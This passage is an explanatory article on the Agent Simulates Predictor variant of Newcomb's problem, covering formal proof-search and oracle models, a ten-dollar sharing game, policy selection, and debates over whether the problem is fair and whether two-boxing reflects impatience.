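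The agent gets $1,000. The predictor forecast the agent's choice correctly without repeating the agent's endless search, because the first three steps show that the agent two-boxes in either case.

One could argue that this agent is right to two-box, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. That is a fair point about this model, where the agent is stronger in one way and weaker in another. But it doesn't fully excuse the agent, which can prove that one-boxing yields nothing but can't take into account that an agent disposed to one-box would have found a full box.

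A second model, based on an idea by Jessica Taylor, removes the length limit N and gives both sides oracles. An ordinary halting oracle can settle any statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", as long as testing each number takes a finite calculation. It does this by determining whether a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping at the first failure, will ever stop. A second-level oracle can determine whether programs that consult an ordinary oracle will ever stop.

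In this model, one side uses an ordinary oracle to find out what ZFC can prove. The other uses a second-level oracle to find out what follows from PA with every true statement of the "every number passes" kind added as an axiom.

The argument needs one fact. For the statements that matter here, such as "the agent one-boxes", ZFC can prove that the statement is true exactly when extended PA proves it. One direction is easy, because ZFC can prove that extended PA never proves anything false. For the other direction, suppose the statement is true. It is built from claims that every number passes some test and claims that some number fails one. The true claims of the first kind are already axioms of extended PA, and extended PA can prove any true claim of the second kind by checking a number that fails. So extended PA can prove the whole statement.

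From there, the reasoning is the same as in Slepnev's model, and so are the results:

| Agent | Predictor | Agent's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, all proofs | $1,000,000 |
| PA, all proofs | ZFC, proofs up to length N | $1,000 |
| ZFC, ordinary oracle | Extended PA, second-level oracle | $1,000,000 |
| Extended PA, second-level oracle | ZFC, ordinary oracle | $1,000 |

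In both models, the agent earns a thousand times less when it has the more powerful search.

### Sharing ten dollars

The same thing can happen in a game without boxes. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing.

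A person plays against a UDT agent that is very good at predicting people. She doesn't really understand UDT, but reasons that the agent will foresee whatever number she picks and give the best reply, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which gets it $1, because any higher number would get it nothing. The agent is the better predictor but gets a ninth of what she gets. It would have done better if it had been unable to foresee her choice and both had settled on 5.

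The person's plan works only if the agent always gives the best reply to what it foresees. If the agent instead writes 5 regardless of what it foresees, the person does best by writing 5 too. But this policy is risky, because a person who doesn't know about it, or is too stubborn to care, will write 9, and both will get nothing. Each player would like to be the first to commit to a high number, but if both commit to 9, both get nothing. Drescher's problem doesn't raise this difficulty, because its predictor aims only to predict correctly and isn't competing for the money.

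### Deciding before finding out

LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a page that collects posts about the problem on that online forum, lists two whose titles sum up common reactions: Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* and Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*

Selecting a policy means deciding in advance how to respond to each possible forecast. An agent that is going to run the predictor has four policies to choose from:

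| Policy | Forecast by a predictor that understands the policy | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever the forecast | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever the forecast | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor forecast | Either would be correct | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Neither would be correct | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The last policy makes the agent an avoider. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't reach a forecast, as in Slepnev's model, the agent takes the empty box and gets nothing. The first policy is best, provided the agent sticks to it after learning the forecast.

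It is hard to specify when the agent should choose its policy. If it chooses too soon, it may not yet understand the game, but if it thinks for too long, it may already have worked out the forecast, and taking both boxes will then seem better than any other policy. A human player can decide to stop thinking and one-box, but the early formal versions of UDT had no way to stop. Adding the finite diagonal step would not help, because it keeps an agent's action unprovable for a while, and this predictor needs to prove early that the agent will one-box.

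Some researchers have tried to make agents take their own running time into account. In a related puzzle, the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs a copy of the agent for N steps and, if the copy hasn't finished by then, assumes the agent will two-box. The agent needs to work out within N steps that it should one-box.

This can be surprisingly hard. Suppose the agent searches for a proof by trying every string of bits in order of length, and N is about a trillion and has no pattern, so writing it down takes about 40 bits. A proof about the predictor has to quote the predictor's code, which contains N, so the proof must be longer than 40 bits. The agent must first try all of the roughly one trillion strings of 40 bits, so it uses up its N steps before it reaches the proof.

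The agent can succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. It then looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action and finish within a given number of steps, I get this much", and stops early enough to meet the condition. In the known construction, N must be larger than a doubly exponential function of the proof's length. The obstacle arises partly because the agent tries every string. An agent with a better way to find proofs, or one whose designer supplied the proof, could decide much sooner.

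In another approach, the agent learns from experience over many rounds. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and simulates it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that is too demanding for the predictor to copy. The agent can then learn that the closed box is full whenever it one-boxes without running such a program. It could still run the predictor, but it learns not to because it earns more when it doesn't.

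An agent will find it harder to avoid simulating the predictor if it needs the result for something else, such as handing in a correct copy of the predictor's forecast. It could decide about the boxes first, then run the simulation in a separate subroutine that can't affect that decision. The predictor would have to recognise this separation, and the agent would have to work it out early enough for the predictor to follow.

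### Is the problem unfair?

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the winnings depend only on what the agent does and what the predictor expects it to do. An agent that one-boxes after careful thought does as well as one that one-boxes out of habit, if the predictor gets both right. In Drescher's problem, the method of deciding matters too. Suppose one agent one-boxes immediately, and another one-boxes after running the predictor and doing a long calculation. The predictor can follow the first but not the second, so it may fill the box only for the first. Critics compare this to a game that pays agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Doing badly in such a game is little evidence of poor reasoning.

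The comparison isn't convincing, because a prize for alphabetical order is arbitrary, while a predictor with limited computing power has an obvious reason to treat the two agents differently. An agent can also control how long it thinks, and people often lose money by thinking for too long. The criticism is better when the agent couldn't have known that its thinking would matter, but in Drescher's problem the agent knows the predictor's code.

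Another objection is that the weak predictor might as well be a rock with "two-boxing" written on it. On this view, if the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision, the agent loses because the puzzle stipulates an unfavourable forecast, and it does nothing wrong by taking the $1,000. But unlike a rock, the predictor examined the agent's design and would have made a different forecast for an agent with a different design. Drescher accepts that the forecast doesn't "depend" on the decision in UDT's technical sense. He replies that the puzzle is about whether that is the right sense of "depend", so citing UDT's own definition can't settle it.

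### Is two-boxing a matter of impatience?

There is also a dispute about agents that play repeatedly and care less about later rounds. Suppose the predictor knows nothing about the agent at first, and from then on expects it to do what it did in the previous round. One-boxing now costs the agent $1,000 in this round and gains it $1 million in the next. This is worth doing if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. An agent that values it at less than that should two-box every time. On one view, this agent isn't making a mistake, because it gets what it wants most.

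The opposing view is that impatience can't explain the loss if the predictor is good from the start. Suppose the agent and the predictor have each other's code and some time to think before the first round. The predictor can't simulate everything the agent will do, but it can reason about similar agents and notice what this one decides early on. An agent that settled on one-boxing early would find the million in the first round, so even an agent that cares only about that round should want to do this.

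Defenders of the first view reply that a much stronger agent could run the predictor and do the opposite, so we have no reason to assume the predictor will be right in the first round. They add that the agent would have to learn somehow that the predictor is reliable, perhaps by meeting many such predictors, which would give it the chance to learn that one-boxing earns more money. But being able to defy a forecast doesn't give the agent a reason to do it. The agent wants money, and it can't count on a full box if it defies the predictor.

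The two sides seem to describe different predictors. If the predictor responds only to past choices, an agent that barely cares about the future is right to two-box. If the predictor reads the agent's code and can follow the early part of its reasoning, and the agent had time to see the advantage of deciding early, two-boxing in the first round is a mistake no matter how impatient the agent is.

The difference matters most in a final round that both sides know about. A predictor that learns only from past choices can't punish the agent after that round, so the agent has no reason to one-box in it, however patient it is. If the predictor can work this out, it will leave the last box empty. One-boxing in the round before then can't earn the agent a full box in the last round, and the same reasoning can apply to each earlier round. An agent that can settle on one-boxing early, where the predictor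 can see it, avoids this because its reason for one-boxing doesn't depend on later rounds.
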